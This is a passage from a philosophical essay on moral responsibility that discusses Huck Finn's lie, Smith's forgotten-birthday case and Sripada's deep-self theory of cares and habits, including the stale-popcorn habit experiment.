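Huck's later behaviour makes it harder to believe that he recognised Jim as an equal. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points to the last chapters, in which a family is holding Jim in a cabin on its plantation. Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him. But Tom, who knows that Miss Watson has already freed Jim in her will, prefers to stage an escape like those in adventure novels. For three weeks they fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. They also hide a piece of candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck raises some practical objections to Tom's plans but shows no concern for Jim, and he thinks the candlestick worked very well.

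Huck never doubts that slavery is acceptable, and he feels sorry for the man who owns Jim's children but not for the children. When Jim gives up his chance to escape in order to stay with Tom, who has a bullet in his leg, Huck concludes that Jim is "white inside". He treats Jim as an exception and keeps his opinion of black people in general. Clarke suggests that when Huck lied to the slave hunters, he had unconsciously recognised only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually received. This would explain the lie as well as Arpaly's hypothesis does, and it would explain the later cruelty better. Clarke adds that a lie with this motive would not be praiseworthy by Arpaly's standard, because Huck would not have been responding to Jim's humanity.

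That last step seems too strict. If the hunters had caught Jim, he would probably have ended up on a harsh plantation far from his family, and his suffering there is part of what would have made it wrong to give him up. If that prospect moved Huck, he responded to some of what made the lie right, even if he still thought Jim inferior. He would then deserve some praise, though less than Arpaly gives him.

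It is also uncertain how much the last chapters reveal about Huck. Clarke himself favours reading them as an allegory of race relations after the Civil War, when Southern states that had been forced to free enslaved people kept them in an inferior position. If Twain was using Huck to represent well-meaning whites who went along with this, those chapters are weaker evidence about Huck's mind during the raft journey. Holton thinks Twain stops portraying Huck's psychology carefully in these chapters, and largely sets them aside.

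Holton has a different doubt, about the lie itself. When Twain read the episode in public about ten years after finishing the novel, he added lines to it. In one, Huck says as he paddles away that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". In another, he complains that his conscience would have tormented him just as much if he had given Jim up. Holton concludes that Huck was not acting against his judgment when he lied, because by then he had no settled judgment to act against. On Holton's view, Huck was weak-willed only in that he abandoned a resolution.

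The additions are good evidence of how Twain came to see Huck. They fit less well with the published text, where Huck returns to the raft saying he knew very well he had done wrong. Holton suggests that Huck may mean wrong according to his conscience, which he is beginning to distrust. That reading is possible but not the most natural one, since Huck has just called himself a coward for failing to turn Jim in.

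### Could anyone be like Arpaly's Huck?

Arpaly has said that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly. In *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, she uses "Huck Finn case" for any case in which someone does the right thing for the reasons that make it right while believing that it is wrong. Her argument depends on whether such people exist and deserve praise. Holton thinks she sets aside the question of interpretation too quickly, because readers admire Huck after spending many pages with him, and we can't assume that they would feel the same about a boy with different thoughts. This is a good reason to consider an example that does not come from the novel.

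Arpaly gives the example of Ted, who says he isn't a very moral person because he drinks, gambles and doesn't mind that his brother is gay. He does care that people not be miserable and that his friends be happy. When his friend Clarissa is in a crisis, he buys them both a drink so that she can relax and talk about it, although he believes that drinking is immoral. He does not struggle with himself or feel much of anything. Like many people, Ted acts better than his principles tell him to.

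Holton calls acting for a moral reason without being aware of doing so "moral blindsight", after a condition in which people can avoid obstacles they are apparently unaware of seeing. He accepts that moral blindsight is possible but expects it to be rare, because people like to think well of themselves and would probably notice a creditable motive. He also thinks that sympathy produces moral beliefs directly, much as seeing a thing makes us believe it is there. We can overrule such a belief, but we will then feel conflicted, as Huck does.

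These doubts apply more strongly to Arpaly's Huck than to Ted. Huck would have to be moved by a perception of Jim that he has never consciously registered, whereas Ted knows exactly why he is buying the drinks. Ted lacks only the belief that helping Clarissa in this way is right, and his bad theory of morality is enough to explain why he lacks it.

The philosopher Zoë Johnson King argued in 2020 that moral blindsight could not earn anyone praise, because a person who has no idea that she is performing an act of a certain kind performs it by accident and deserves no credit for it. Holton replies with an example of an automatic action, turning a bicycle. The rider first turns the handlebars briefly away from the bend, so that the bicycle leans into it. Most cyclists have no idea that they do this, but they learned to do it and do it reliably when they need to, so it is hardly an accident. Holton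 thinks some small slights and kindnesses may be similar. Huck's lie is different, because Huck notices it and worries about it afterwards.

One may also accept Arpaly's account of Huck's mind but deny that he deserves praise. James Montmarquet argues that Huck may be blameless for lacking the belief that he should help Jim, and so for not acting on it, but that being blameless is not the same as being praiseworthy. Craig Taylor, in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012), replies that many everyday moral responses to other people do not depend on moral beliefs about them. This seems true of much unreflective kindness. Someone who lowers her voice when a friend looks upset need not believe that she ought to, and the friend may still be right to think her considerate. Huck is a harder case because he believes he ought to do the opposite of what he does.

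Huck believes his lie is wrong, and both giving and denying him credit for it have implications that are hard to accept. If Eve gives Sasha poison believing it is vitamins, she is not to blame, and if she gives him vitamins believing they are poison, she deserves no credit. Arpaly argues that if moral ignorance excuses people in the way factual ignorance does, it should also take away credit in the same way. Anyone who excuses a man for returning a runaway slave because he sincerely thought it right must then deny Huck credit for his lie. Anyone who praises Huck must be willing to blame people who do wrong while believing they are doing right.

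### The Huck who turns Jim in

In *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Rudy-Hiller imagines a Huck with the same character who overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in. Rudy-Hiller calls this inverse enkrasia. The agent does wrong by following a mistaken considered judgment that, without her knowing it, goes against what she most deeply cares about.

Rudy-Hiller gives two more examples. In one, which comes from Sripada, a man with a puritan upbringing acts on his judgment that sex is sinful and rudely rejects a gentle romantic advance. In the other, a young admirer of the novelist Ayn Rand believes in selfishness but is habitually generous. One day she notices that her conduct doesn't match her theory, and she scornfully refuses to volunteer for a charity. Rudy-Hiller thinks all three people are to blame.

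This is awkward for real-self theories that give reflection no special authority. Rudy-Hiller concentrates on Sripada's theory, in which a person is responsible for an action only if at least one of her cares is among the motives that decisively produce it, since otherwise the action doesn't express her deep self. Huck does not care about preserving slavery. If he turns Jim in merely because he judges that he should, the betrayal doesn't express his deep self, and Sripada must say that Huck isn't responsible for it. Rudy-Hiller concludes that people can be responsible for acts that don't express their deep selves, though he still holds that blame depends on quality of will. Huck would show ill will towards Jim by treating a bad reason as sufficient for betraying him, even if he did so only once.

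A defender of the theory might say that a boy with Huck's cares could never have turned Jim in. Rudy-Hiller replies that people's praise for the original Huck does not depend on his being incapable of betrayal. Huck sincerely judged that he ought to report Jim, which gave him some motive to do it, and on another day he might have acted on that motive.

Sripada also allows that a person's cares can conflict, and that an act may express only a small part of the self. But even that part must be a care, and the judgment that moves this Huck does not come from one. Shoemaker's 2015 theory counts both cares and evaluative judgments as part of the self, but it excludes judgments that result from false consciousness. Rudy-Hiller says that if Shoemaker dropped this exclusion, he would be blaming people for their bad judgments whatever their source, and would no longer need a real self to explain why.

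Perhaps a realistic Huck would care about slavery a little, since growing up in a society tends to make people care about its rules. Rudy-Hiller answers with the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip. Someone who has kept strictly kosher since childhood because of habit and upbringing may suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to her. Sripada can't easily reject this possibility, because he says that people can be wrong about what they care about, and he describes the puritan as wrong in this way.

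The most promising reply is that these acts express other cares. Huck may care about property rights and the Rand admirer about not conforming, just as Sripada's puritan may care about pleasing his family and his church. Rudy-Hiller objects that almost any act would then express the agent's self. The unwilling addict would express his care for pleasure, and a man forced at gunpoint to drive a getaway car would express his care for staying alive. To keep excusing the addict and the driver, the theorist has to ask whether the agent cares about the specific thing at issue, which in Huck's case is slavery. Rudy-Hiller concedes that betraying Jim would express Huck's self if Huck ranked property above Jim's welfare. But Huck might be a petty thief with little respect for property who would turn Jim in only because he believed it was right.

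Even this Huck may care about doing right. He feels guilty when he thinks he has done wrong and relieved when he decides to reform, as people who care about doing right typically do. Sripada could therefore say that the betrayal expresses this care and that Huck is responsible for it after all. But caring about doing right is not a fault, so it can't explain why we blame him. We blame him for disregarding Jim, and on Rudy-Hiller's description that disregard is not a lasting feature of his character.

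All this relies on the intuition that the three agents are blameworthy, which may be less secure for someone as likeable as Huck. Rudy-Hiller admits that evidence about ordinary people's reactions would help. The closest studies are about the original story. Shoemaker (Oxford University Press, 2015) reports that people did not think moral ignorance made someone like Huck any less praiseworthy, but we cannot infer from this how they would judge the betrayal.

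The whole-self theory is less vulnerable to the objection than Sripada's because it counts Huck's judgment as part of him, though a shallow part that his deep concern for Jim opposes. On this theory, Huck can deserve some blame for the betrayal, but much less than a committed racist would. Rudy-Hiller also thinks Huck would be less blameworthy than a wholehearted racist. If that is right, Huck could be to blame for a deliberate act even though it was worse evidence of his values than his unplanned lie.

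## A forgotten birthday and what failing to notice reveals

In a 2005 paper, the philosopher Angela Smith described forgetting a close friend's birthday. It had never come to mind, so she had not decided to ignore it, but both she and her friend felt that she owed an apology. Huck knew that he was lying, and the man in the meeting interrupted somebody, but Smith's friend could not point to anything Smith had done. Any apology she owed was for failing to think of the birthday.

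Volitionists hold that people are responsible only for what they have chosen, directly or indirectly. They would look for an earlier choice, such as a decision not to bother with a diary. Smith thinks she could be responsible for forgetting the birthday even without such a choice.

### From what matters to what comes to mind

She starts from the claim that what people notice, remember and feel normally depends on what they judge important. Benchimol (2012) gives everyday examples in *The Significance of Unintentional Omission*, a dissertation that Smith supervised. When he reads a menu with a friend who works in graphic design, she notices the typeface and he doesn't. He has loved aircraft since childhood, and he notices jets overhead that his companions hear but pay no attention to.

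Smith takes a more sinister example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man discussing how to deal with business rivals says that having them killed is of course an option, but should be ruled out from the start. He rejects murder, but it is disturbing that he saw it as an option at all. Smith thinks murder would not have occurred to him as a serious option if he had been fully committed to the judgment that killing people is no way to get ahead.

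The judgment need not be conscious, as with the egalitarian who distrusts a stranger because of race. Smith uses "judgment" to mean a fairly stable tendency to treat something as significant, and people often discover these tendencies from their own reactions. Someone may learn that she values intellectual freedom above money only when she has to choose between a university post and a career in law.

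We can assess judgments as reasonable or mistaken, and ask people to defend them. If forgetting the birthday reflects a judgment about how much the friend matters, we can assess the forgetting in the same way. It follows that Smith is responsible for forgetting, although she did not choose to forget. Smith (2008) calls this the "rational relations view" in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*. On this view, a person is responsible for something if it reflects her judgment in a way that makes it appropriate, in principle, to ask her to justify it. Being responsible in this sense only opens her to moral appraisal, and she may deserve praise, blame or neither.

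Smith points out that people make such demands all the time, as when they ask how someone could have forgotten an anniversary or what he finds so funny. In E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*, Margaret is furious with her husband for condemning her sister's affair after Margaret has forgiven his. She blames him for failing to see the connection, though he never chose to miss it. According to Smith, being called ugly may hurt, but it gives a person nothing to defend, whereas being called selfish challenges her to explain herself.

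### Asking for reasons

Smith's view develops one that T. M. Scanlon published in 1998. Scanlon held that people are responsible for their "judgment-sensitive attitudes" and for whatever expresses them. An ideally rational person would have such an attitude whenever she judged there was sufficient reason for it, and lose it when she judged there was not. Beliefs, intentions, fears and contempt are judgment-sensitive, unlike headaches.

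Forgetting is not an attitude, so Scanlon's definition does not cover it directly. Smith adds that what a person notices or remembers is connected to her standing judgments. She and Scanlon also differ over blame. Smith still accepts that moral criticism contains a demand for justification, an idea she notes he had backed away from by 2008.

Pamela Hieronymi explains answerability in terms of the questions a person has settled. If a teacher intends to mark essays tonight, she has settled the question of what to do, and others can ask why she thinks that is the thing to do. If she believes it will rain, she has settled whether it will. She controls these attitudes by answering those questions, not by managing the attitudes from outside, as she would move a book across a table. This account is harder to apply to the forgotten birthday, because Smith did not consider whether to ring her friend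 and decide against it.

Archer, in *Salience and what matters*, extends this kind of control to noticing. Suppose you are so struck by a blind date's good looks that you fail to notice how rude they are to the waiter. Archer thinks that having their looks stand out to you in this way is the same thing as evaluating looks as what matters most in that situation. She reads Smith as holding that a separate, longer-standing judgment causes and rationally explains what stands out. She objects that this explains why we can criticise your general outlook, but not why we can criticise you for what you noticed. Her own proposal works better for noticing than for forgetting. She allows that someone who fails to notice something may have made no evaluation of it, and then it is unclear what we could ask them to defend.

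Smith, Scanlon and Hieronymi all use the test of whether it makes sense to ask the person for her reasons. It makes no sense to ask someone to justify her height, because "Why are you so short?" can only be a question about causes. But "Why did you forget?" is usually a question about causes too, since nobody forgets for a reason, and "I was up all night with the baby" is a good answer to it. A demand for reasons makes sense here only if it concerns a judgment behind the forgetting, such as that the birthday was not worth keeping in mind. So we can't apply the test until we know whether there was such a judgment.

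Smith accepts that a judgment can cause something without making the person answerable for it. In an example of hers that Archer discusses, a speaker feels sick before a talk because she thinks the talk is important and that she could easily fail. Her judgment causes the nausea but gives her no reason to be sick. Judging that a friend matters, by contrast, does give someone a reason to remember her birthday. But remembering is only what ought to follow from that judgment, and Smith describes the connection as an ideal of rationality that people do not always meet. Someone may therefore value her friend as much as she should and still forget, so the inference from forgetting to not valuing the friend enough is the weakest step in the argument.

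### From "forgot" to "does not care enough"

Benchimol treats forgetting as evidence of what a person thinks important, though other facts can undermine that evidence. Lina has promised to water a neighbour's gardenia by nine in the morning, and at ten to ten she is still asleep. She isn't judging anything at that moment, so Benchimol looks at the evening before, when she went to bed without thinking of her promise or setting an alarm. This is some evidence that she didn't think the promise important. It would no longer support that conclusion if she had come home exhausted from visiting her best friend, who was unconscious in hospital.

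How much a lapse reveals depends on how much more likely it is in someone who doesn't care than in someone who does. Suppose nine in ten of our apparently close friends really care about us, a friend who cares forgets our birthday one year in 20, and a friend who doesn't care forgets it every other year. If a friend forgets once, the probability that she doesn't care rises from 10% to about 53%. Now suppose her father has just died, and that soon after such a loss, friends who care forget 40% of the time and friends who don't care forget 60% of the time. The probability then rises only to about 14%. The numbers are invented, but forgetting can clearly lose most of its value as evidence even when grief doesn't make it inevitable.

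If the friend forgets again in a second ordinary year, the probability rises to about 92%, assuming the two lapses are independent. They may not be, because some people have a poor memory for dates and forget them every year, so it helps to know what else she forgets. If she also misses her own dental appointments, her memory is probably at fault. If she never misses an important client's birthday, the friend whose birthday she forgot has more reason to feel hurt.

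A changed routine can also explain a lapse. Perhaps she relied for years on a kitchen calendar and lost it when she moved house. This explanation is weaker if her friend was talking about the party the day before.

Dismay and a late phone call when she realises also suggest that she cared all along, although she may only be embarrassed. Her precautions may reveal more than the lapse does, because someone who knows that she forgets dates, and who cares about this one, will probably write it down. *Mnemonic agency?* describes many acts of remembering as extended processes that people can monitor and guide, and mentions strategies for anyone who cares about not harming others through forgetfulness.

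"I was too busy" is an ambiguous excuse. If she was busy looking after a sick child, forgetting the birthday reveals little about the friendship. If she had taken on extra work for a bonus, her busyness partly reflects her priorities, but it still may not show how much the friend matters to her overall. Archer observes that the person who matters most to you is often not the most prominent thing in your mind, because urgent work or whoever happens to be speaking takes your attention.

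People often seem willing to excuse forgetting. The Conversation's *How often do people forget things about one another?* describes a study of times when people found that someone had forgotten something about them. They were usually understanding and made an excuse for the other person, such as that she had met too many people in the last couple of days. But only 8% of the lapses involved obligations or promises, while 48% involved personal details, often between people who were not close. Close friends may therefore be less forgiving about a forgotten birthday.

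Benchimol says that a failure of awareness reflects a person's judgments if it is evidence of those judgments. That can't be enough for responsibility, because the speaker's nausea is also evidence that she thinks her talk important. His claim that the failure must depend on the person's judgments is more plausible. But then we can have good evidence that someone has a careless attitude and still be wrong to blame her, because this time she failed to notice only because she was tired.

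### What the apology was for

Levy doubts that the apology shows Smith to be responsible. A passenger who stumbles onto someone's toe also says sorry, but in doing so he denies responsibility. Levy thinks Smith's apology may similarly have served to reassure her friend that Smith still valued her. Smith agrees that reassurance is part of the point of such apologies.

We can tell the two kinds of apology apart by asking whether the other person could reasonably refuse to forgive. The passenger who stumbled isn't asking for forgiveness, and it would be odd to withhold it. If Smith's friend could reasonably say that she wasn't ready to forgive Smith, the apology was more than reassurance.

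Levy also points out that Smith mentioned being busy. If busyness explains why she forgot, on her own theory the lapse does not reflect her judgment and she isn't responsible for it. This is a good objection to the example, though not to the theory. Smith could answer that busyness explained only part of the lapse, but she would need more facts about the friendship to support this.

In Levy's view, Smith was responsible only if she could reasonably have been expected to do something that would have made remembering more likely. Smith replies that her friend expects her to remember, not just to take steps towards remembering. She adds that one can forget those steps too. If responsibility for forgetting them requires still earlier steps, there may be a regress. Levy can stop the regress at a step that Smith knowingly skipped, and say that if there was no such step, she wasn't responsible.

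Benchimol tests volitionism with the case of Mikael, who thinks of booking a table for his anniversary while driving in heavy traffic. He sensibly puts it off and never thinks of it again. The only choice he made was a good one, so a volitionist cannot trace any blame to it. Benchimol thinks that Mikael may still be to blame for forgetting. But a volitionist could accept that he isn't, and his thinking of booking a table at all suggests that he cared.

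### Attitudes that resist judgment

Some attitudes persist even when the person judges that there is no reason for them. Smith considers someone who fears spiders but sincerely says they aren't dangerous. She thinks his fear reflects a judgment that they are dangerous, so he holds two conflicting judgments and is answerable for both. Benchimol says the same of plane passengers who notice every bump while insisting that flying is safe.

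If every stubborn feeling is a sign of a hidden judgment, however, no feeling could count against the theory. Smith avoids this by exempting genuine phobias. She also exempts a man hypnotized to think "Jones is evil" whenever the phone rings, although Jones is his best friend and the thought baffles him. She admits she has not fully explained why a phobia lacks the required connection to the person's judgments.

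Archer describes a parent with obsessive-compulsive disorder who can't attend to her child's stories about school because she hasn't washed her hands in the last half-hour. She knows this doesn't matter. She may be making two conflicting evaluations at once, or wavering between them. Her unwashed hands may also intrude on her attention without her evaluating them as important. Archer does not choose between these descriptions.

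It might help to ask what would change the attitude. If a nervous passenger relaxes when the pilot explains the turbulence, their fear responds to evidence of danger, however imperfectly. A person with a phobia may fear a spider just as much when it is behind glass. We can distinguish the clear cases this way, though many fears will fall in between.

Scanlon's definition can't make this distinction by itself. An ideally rational person would lose a fear on judging it groundless, so fear is the kind of attitude the definition covers, and a phobia is a fear. Levy objects to appealing to what is "in principle" under the control of reason. He imagines that most intelligent species in the galaxy can alter their height by their judgments. Human height would then belong to a usually judgment-sensitive kind, but we would be no more responsible for it than we are now. Similarly, a driver whose steering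 wheel has come off doesn't control her car just because cars are in principle controllable.

Benchimol, who credits Smith with the point, distinguishes an attitude that would survive a change of judgment from one that depends on a judgment the person can't help making. A person's height and phobias would stay the same if his judgments changed. A committed racist's contempt depends on his judgment of other people, even if his upbringing makes that judgment very hard to give up. This distinction answers the example of height, but it leaves open why anyone should be to blame for a judgment he can't help making.

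### Bad or blameworthy

Levy answers that such a person may be bad without being blameworthy, and that attributionists wrongly treat these as the same. One of his examples is Phineas Gage, a sober and hardworking man who became dissolute and antisocial after an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. On Scanlon's view, Gage became responsible for his new attitudes once the change was permanent, provided he did not reject them. Levy thinks Gage was disagreeable but not to blame.

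He adds the case of a neuroscientist who makes a man's character worse by altering his brain. If the change is permanent, Scanlon's view implies that the man is to blame for what he does the next day. If the neuroscientist soon reverses it, he is not to blame. His blameworthiness would then depend on whether she has preserved the tissue she removed, which is a serious problem for a test based on permanence. Smith can avoid this problem by asking only whether the man's attitudes reflect his judgments at the time, but a judgment implanted yesterday seems no more his own than the desire that a hypnotist implanted overnight.

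Smith agrees that some things are bad without being blameworthy, such as poor hearing or a dog's vicious temper. But to call an ordinary adult cruel is to say that he gives no weight to other people's pain, and we can ask him to defend doing so. She discusses Robert Harris, a murderer who suffered horrific abuse as a child. He may not have been responsible for becoming cruel, but she thinks he was responsible for the judgments his cruelty expressed. Denying this would mean treating him as someone to be managed rather than reasoned with. Smith allows that his childhood may make him open to less serious criticism.

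Levy had already objected that asking people to justify an attitude is forward-looking. It draws their attention to a flaw, and they may be responsible for it from then on, but it doesn't follow that they were responsible before. This account is plausible for some demands for justification, but less plausible for the friend's, because the friend is hurt about a birthday that has passed and may not be trying to improve anyone.

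The friend's hurt does not settle the matter in Smith's favour either. People are hurt to learn that they matter less to someone than they thought, even when that person has done nothing wrong, as happens when love is not returned. The friend is entitled to blame Smith only if Smith also owed her more. Close friends do owe each other some attention, but a colleague who forgot the same birthday might care even less and have done nothing wrong.

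### When affection has faded

Shoemaker argues that some attitudes are attributable to a person although she is not answerable for them. His examples include the killer's mother and a woman who still cares about her former husband though she knows he treated her horribly. He also argues that people can be responsible for being irrational, though nobody is irrational because they judge it worthwhile. Smith replies that the man who fears spiders is responsible for his irrationality only because he is responsible for the two conflicting attitudes. She compares this with racism, which she does not think a person must answer for in addition to the contempt and the refusals to hire.

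The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people often react first and invent their justifications afterwards, which may favour Shoemaker's view. Smith answers that a quick reaction may still contain an appraisal the person isn't aware of. She thinks no experiment has yet shown whether such reactions amount to evaluative judgments.

Suppose someone forgets a friend's birthday because her affection has slowly faded, but she would still sincerely say that the friend is as admirable as ever and deserves to be remembered. Smith would look for a judgment that she has not admitted to herself. Shoemaker could say that she has come to care less, for no reason that she could give or withdraw. Shoemaker's explanation seems more natural for many friendships that lapse. If it is right, forgetting the birthday can show what she cares about even though her judgments have not changed.

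## A habitual smile and the cares behind habits

Yuko has just moved to the American Midwest. One day she happens to smile at a stranger as she passes him, and he beams back. She cares about other people's happiness, so this gives her a burst of pleasure, which makes her more likely to smile at the next person she meets. In time she smiles at strangers out of habit. She may not know why she does it, or even that she does it, and she might be surprised to see herself doing it on video.

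Sripada used Yuko's habitual smile as an example in 2016 when he set out his theory of the deep self. He thinks the smile can fully express her care for others, even though she has never reflected on her motive or made any judgment about strangers. His theory also fits the woman who forgets a friend's birthday because her affection has faded. She has lost a care without changing her judgments. It is less clear that a habit stays connected to the care that it developed from.

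### What makes something a care

On Sripada's account, a care is an attitude with four kinds of effect, on a person's motives, commitments, judgments and emotions.

Caring about something means wanting it for its own sake. Katya wants to catch a bus so that she can get to class, finish a chemistry requirement, and eventually become a doctor. She wants to be a doctor because she cares about helping people in need, and she has no further purpose in helping them. Most desires, like her desire to catch the bus, depend on other desires, so cares are fairly rare.

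Someone who cares about a thing is also committed to continuing to care about it. If a pill could erase the attachment, she might decide to take it, but she could not be indifferent, and part of her would feel a loss. By contrast, she might not mind at all if she lost an ordinary desire, such as a liking for one brand of tea.

Caring about something also disposes people to judge it favourably. A man who cares about his talent for opera will tend to think that developing it is worthwhile and that he has reason to practise. People's emotions also respond to how the things they care about are faring. In Sripada's example, Paul cares about children driven from their homes by war in Sudan. He is anxious when the United Nations is about to consider a resolution that would harm them, glad when someone helps them, and sad when things get worse.

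Sripada argues that anything with all four effects must matter to the person. It would be very strange to say that Paul is alienated from his concern for these children if he wants them to be safe for its own sake, would hate to stop wanting it, thinks it good, and grieves when they suffer. Since the deep self consists of the attitudes that determine what is important to someone, Sripada concludes that it consists of cares. Whether an attitude is a care does not depend on what the person believes about it, so the man with the puritan upbringing can be wrong about himself.

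The pill is a useful test for the unwilling addict. He may want the drug for its own sake, but he would be delighted to lose the craving, so the craving isn't a care. Other cases are less clear because some of the four effects can occur without the others. The serial killer's mother grieves for her son and would not want to stop loving him, but she judges him worthless. Sripada requires only a disposition to judge favourably, so he can say that she has this disposition and overrules it. He also says there is always a fact about whether an attitude is a care, but it would be surprising if every fading friendship had a precise moment at which the care ended.

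### From a care to an action

Jimmy's son has gone missing in Afghanistan. Jimmy worries about him so much that he gets a severe headache, and he takes an aspirin. His care for his son caused him to take it, but taking it does not express that care, just as the opera lover's yawn does not express her love of opera.

Sripada's definition of expression is meant to exclude such cases. An action expresses a motive if and only if the motive exerts enough motivational influence in favour of the action while the psychological mechanisms that produce the action are operating. The action expresses the person's self if and only if that motive is one of her cares. Jimmy's care for his son made him worry, but only his wish to get rid of the pain favoured taking an aspirin. If he had taken the aspirin so that he could join the search, his care for his son would have favoured taking it, and the act would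 have expressed that care.

A care can influence an action in several ways. When Juan deliberates about whether to leave work for his son's baseball game, his care for his son adds weight to going. Ten-year-old Reza has enjoyed an afternoon with Elian, the boy next door. The next day, his mother asks whether he wants to watch television or go out, and going out looks more attractive. He can't say why, but Sripada thinks Reza's care for friendship has attached a good feeling to the idea. Yuko's care influences her learning by making a returned smile rewarding.

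Sripada suspects that many whims have a similar source. Jill suddenly decides to go to an amusement park and says the idea came from nowhere, but she probably cares about seeing friends or having new experiences. This example is less convincing than Reza's. A care as general as enjoying new experiences would favour almost any outing, so we learn very little about Jill by hearing that her trip expresses it.

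People do not choose their emotions, but emotions can also express cares. A film director cares only about his own professional success. His adoring son has followed him into the business. At an awards ceremony where the father expects to win several prizes, the son wins a prestigious one, and the father feels nothing but jealousy. Many psychologists and philosophers hold that an emotion starts with an appraisal, a fast, automatic assessment of what an event means for one's motives. Because the father cares about outshining everyone, he is inclined to see the prize as something his son has taken from him. His jealousy expresses what he cares about, even though he could not get rid of it by deciding to.

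By contrast, Sripada thinks that a woman with a phobia of house spiders is not expressing a care for her safety, because the sight of the spider sets off her fear directly. This may explain why a phobia seems not to reflect on a person as other fears do, which Smith found hard to explain. But the explanation depends on an assumption about how phobias work, and a nervous person who worries about being bitten may be somewhere in between.

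### The father who went dancing

Indifference is a problem for a theory that explains what an action expresses by how the agent's cares influence it. For example, a young father who takes little interest in his baby daughter might go to a club with his friends on the night of her birthday party. His absence seems to express how little he cares about her, but a care he doesn't have can't influence what he does.

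Sripada answers that the father has priorities, a settled ranking in which partying comes far above his daughter, and that this ranking favours going to the club. Having such a ranking is more than liking parties and, separately, lacking interest in her. The man who shoved his way to his favourite seat on the subway presumably had a ranking too, in which getting the seat came well above sparing other people's feet.

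This is harder to apply when nothing competes with what the person neglects. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday may spend the evening watching a television programme she doesn't much like. She did not prefer the programme to ringing her friend, because ringing never came to mind. Sripada could say that cares also guide attention. In another of his examples, Raymond falls in love with his housemate Millicent and starts noticing small details about her. A friend who matters less will presumably come to mind less often. But then the person forgets because her care for her friend has too little influence, while Sripada's definition requires a care to influence her in favour of what she does.

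Sripada also uses priorities to excuse the unwilling addict, whose drug use might seem to express a care for pleasure. The addict ranks his health and relationships far above that pleasure, so taking the drug does not express his self.

Elsewhere, though, Sripada holds that an action can express the self even if it expresses only a small part of it. When a woman devoted to her husband flirts with a colleague out of vanity, her flirting expresses that vanity even though her other cares oppose it. A dieter who gives in to temptation may similarly express self-indulgence. But the dieter also seems to rank her health above the pleasure of eating, and it is not obvious why this ranking doesn't excuse her if the addict's ranking excuses him. Perhaps the dieter would be sorry to lose her love of food, while the addict would happily take a pill to end his craving. If so, the difference depends on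 attachments that a single lapse would not reveal.

### Stale popcorn

Many psychologists would doubt that Yuko's smile still has much to do with her cares. They see a habit as a link in memory between a situation and a response. People usually form the link by pursuing something they want, but once it is strong, the situation can trigger the response with little influence from the original motive. The usual evidence comes from animals. A rat that has pressed a lever for food many times may keep pressing it when full, or after experimenters have paired the food with a toxin. Psychologists treat this persistence as the defining sign of a habit.

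Neal, Wood and colleagues tested this in *The Pull of the Past* (2011). They recruited 98 people at a campus cinema, ostensibly to rate film trailers, and randomly assigned each a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. Another 60 people ate popcorn in a campus meeting room while watching music videos. After 15 minutes the researchers collected the boxes to weigh what was left. They also asked participants how much they liked the popcorn and how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

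People with strong and weak habits disliked the stale popcorn about equally. On average they gave it 2.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the fresh. In the cinema, people with weak popcorn habits ate about 30 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale. People with strong habits ate roughly 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale. In the meeting room, where they had no such habit, people who often ate popcorn at the cinema ate about 23 percentage points less when it was stale.

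In a second experiment, 89 people in the cinema ate from boxes with a handle that made them use a particular hand. As before, those with strong habits who used their usual hand ate no less stale popcorn than fresh. Those who used the other hand ate about 13 points less of the stale popcorn, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Neal and colleagues think the unfamiliar movement interrupted the habit and let people act on their dislike.

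In a pilot study, 17 of 22 people said they ate popcorn at the cinema because it tasted good, or gave a similar reason. For people with strong habits, this explanation seems to have been incomplete at best.

The claim that they ate the same amount is weaker than it sounds. In the first experiment, people with strong habits in the cinema ate an estimated 10 points or so less of the stale popcorn, and the margin of error means the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 23 points less to 4 points more. The researchers measured habit with a single question about frequency, but people can do something often and have good reasons every time. When the researchers also accounted for how much people liked their popcorn, the evidence that habit had made the difference became weaker in both experiments (p = 0.07 and p = 0.13).

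Later work raises broader doubts about measuring human habits. Fluency and persistence should go together if both are signs of habit, but Gera, Camerer and O'Doherty found the opposite. Douskos (2018), in *Deliberation and Automaticity in Habitual Acts*, points out that many experimenters measure a habit's strength by its power to make people act against their intentions. Such a measure detects habits when they conflict with what people want, and it may reveal little about the many that don't. Douskos also notes that the circumstances that trigger a habit can include a person's aims. John's habit leads him to take his usual route when he is trying to get home, but it would not if he were trying to get somewhere else.

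If people can keep eating popcorn they dislike because they are in a cinema, it is more credible that Yuko might keep smiling at strangers because she is in the street. But the experiment does not show that habits become disconnected from what people care about, because week-old popcorn makes eating a little less pleasant without changing anything they care about.

### When the care has gone

Suppose that after several unhappy years Yuko no longer cares whether strangers are happy, but she still smiles at them. Her old care influenced the learning that produced the smile, so on Sripada's definition the smile may still express that care. But the smile does not express her self, because she no longer has that care. This seems right, since a new neighbour who took the smile as a sign of warmth would be wrong about what Yuko is like now.

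The original Yuko is then more puzzling than she first appeared. Perhaps her care formed the habit during the first few months, and an approaching face is now enough to make her smile. If so, she and the embittered Yuko smile in exactly the same way. The original Yuko still cares, but her care plays no part when she smiles. It is odd to say that her smile expresses this care when it has no more to do with her smile than the embittered Yuko's lost care has to do with hers.

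We could require that the care still sustain the habit. Suppose Yuko moves to a city where people find it unsettling when strangers smile at them. If she is dismayed to learn this, and the smile gradually disappears, her care was still keeping the habit in place even though it played no part in any particular smile. The popcorn results suggest that the habit would not stop immediately. Her dismay, and any attempt to stop, would be better evidence of what she cares about than whether she smiled at the next passer-by.

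The smile alone also doesn't show which care trained it. The pleasure of a returned smile might come from seeing someone happy or from being liked, and the history of smiles and rewards could be the same in either case. Sripada stipulates that Yuko cares about others' happiness. Someone who knew her could look for evidence of this in how she reacts when another person cheers a stranger up and she gets no credit.

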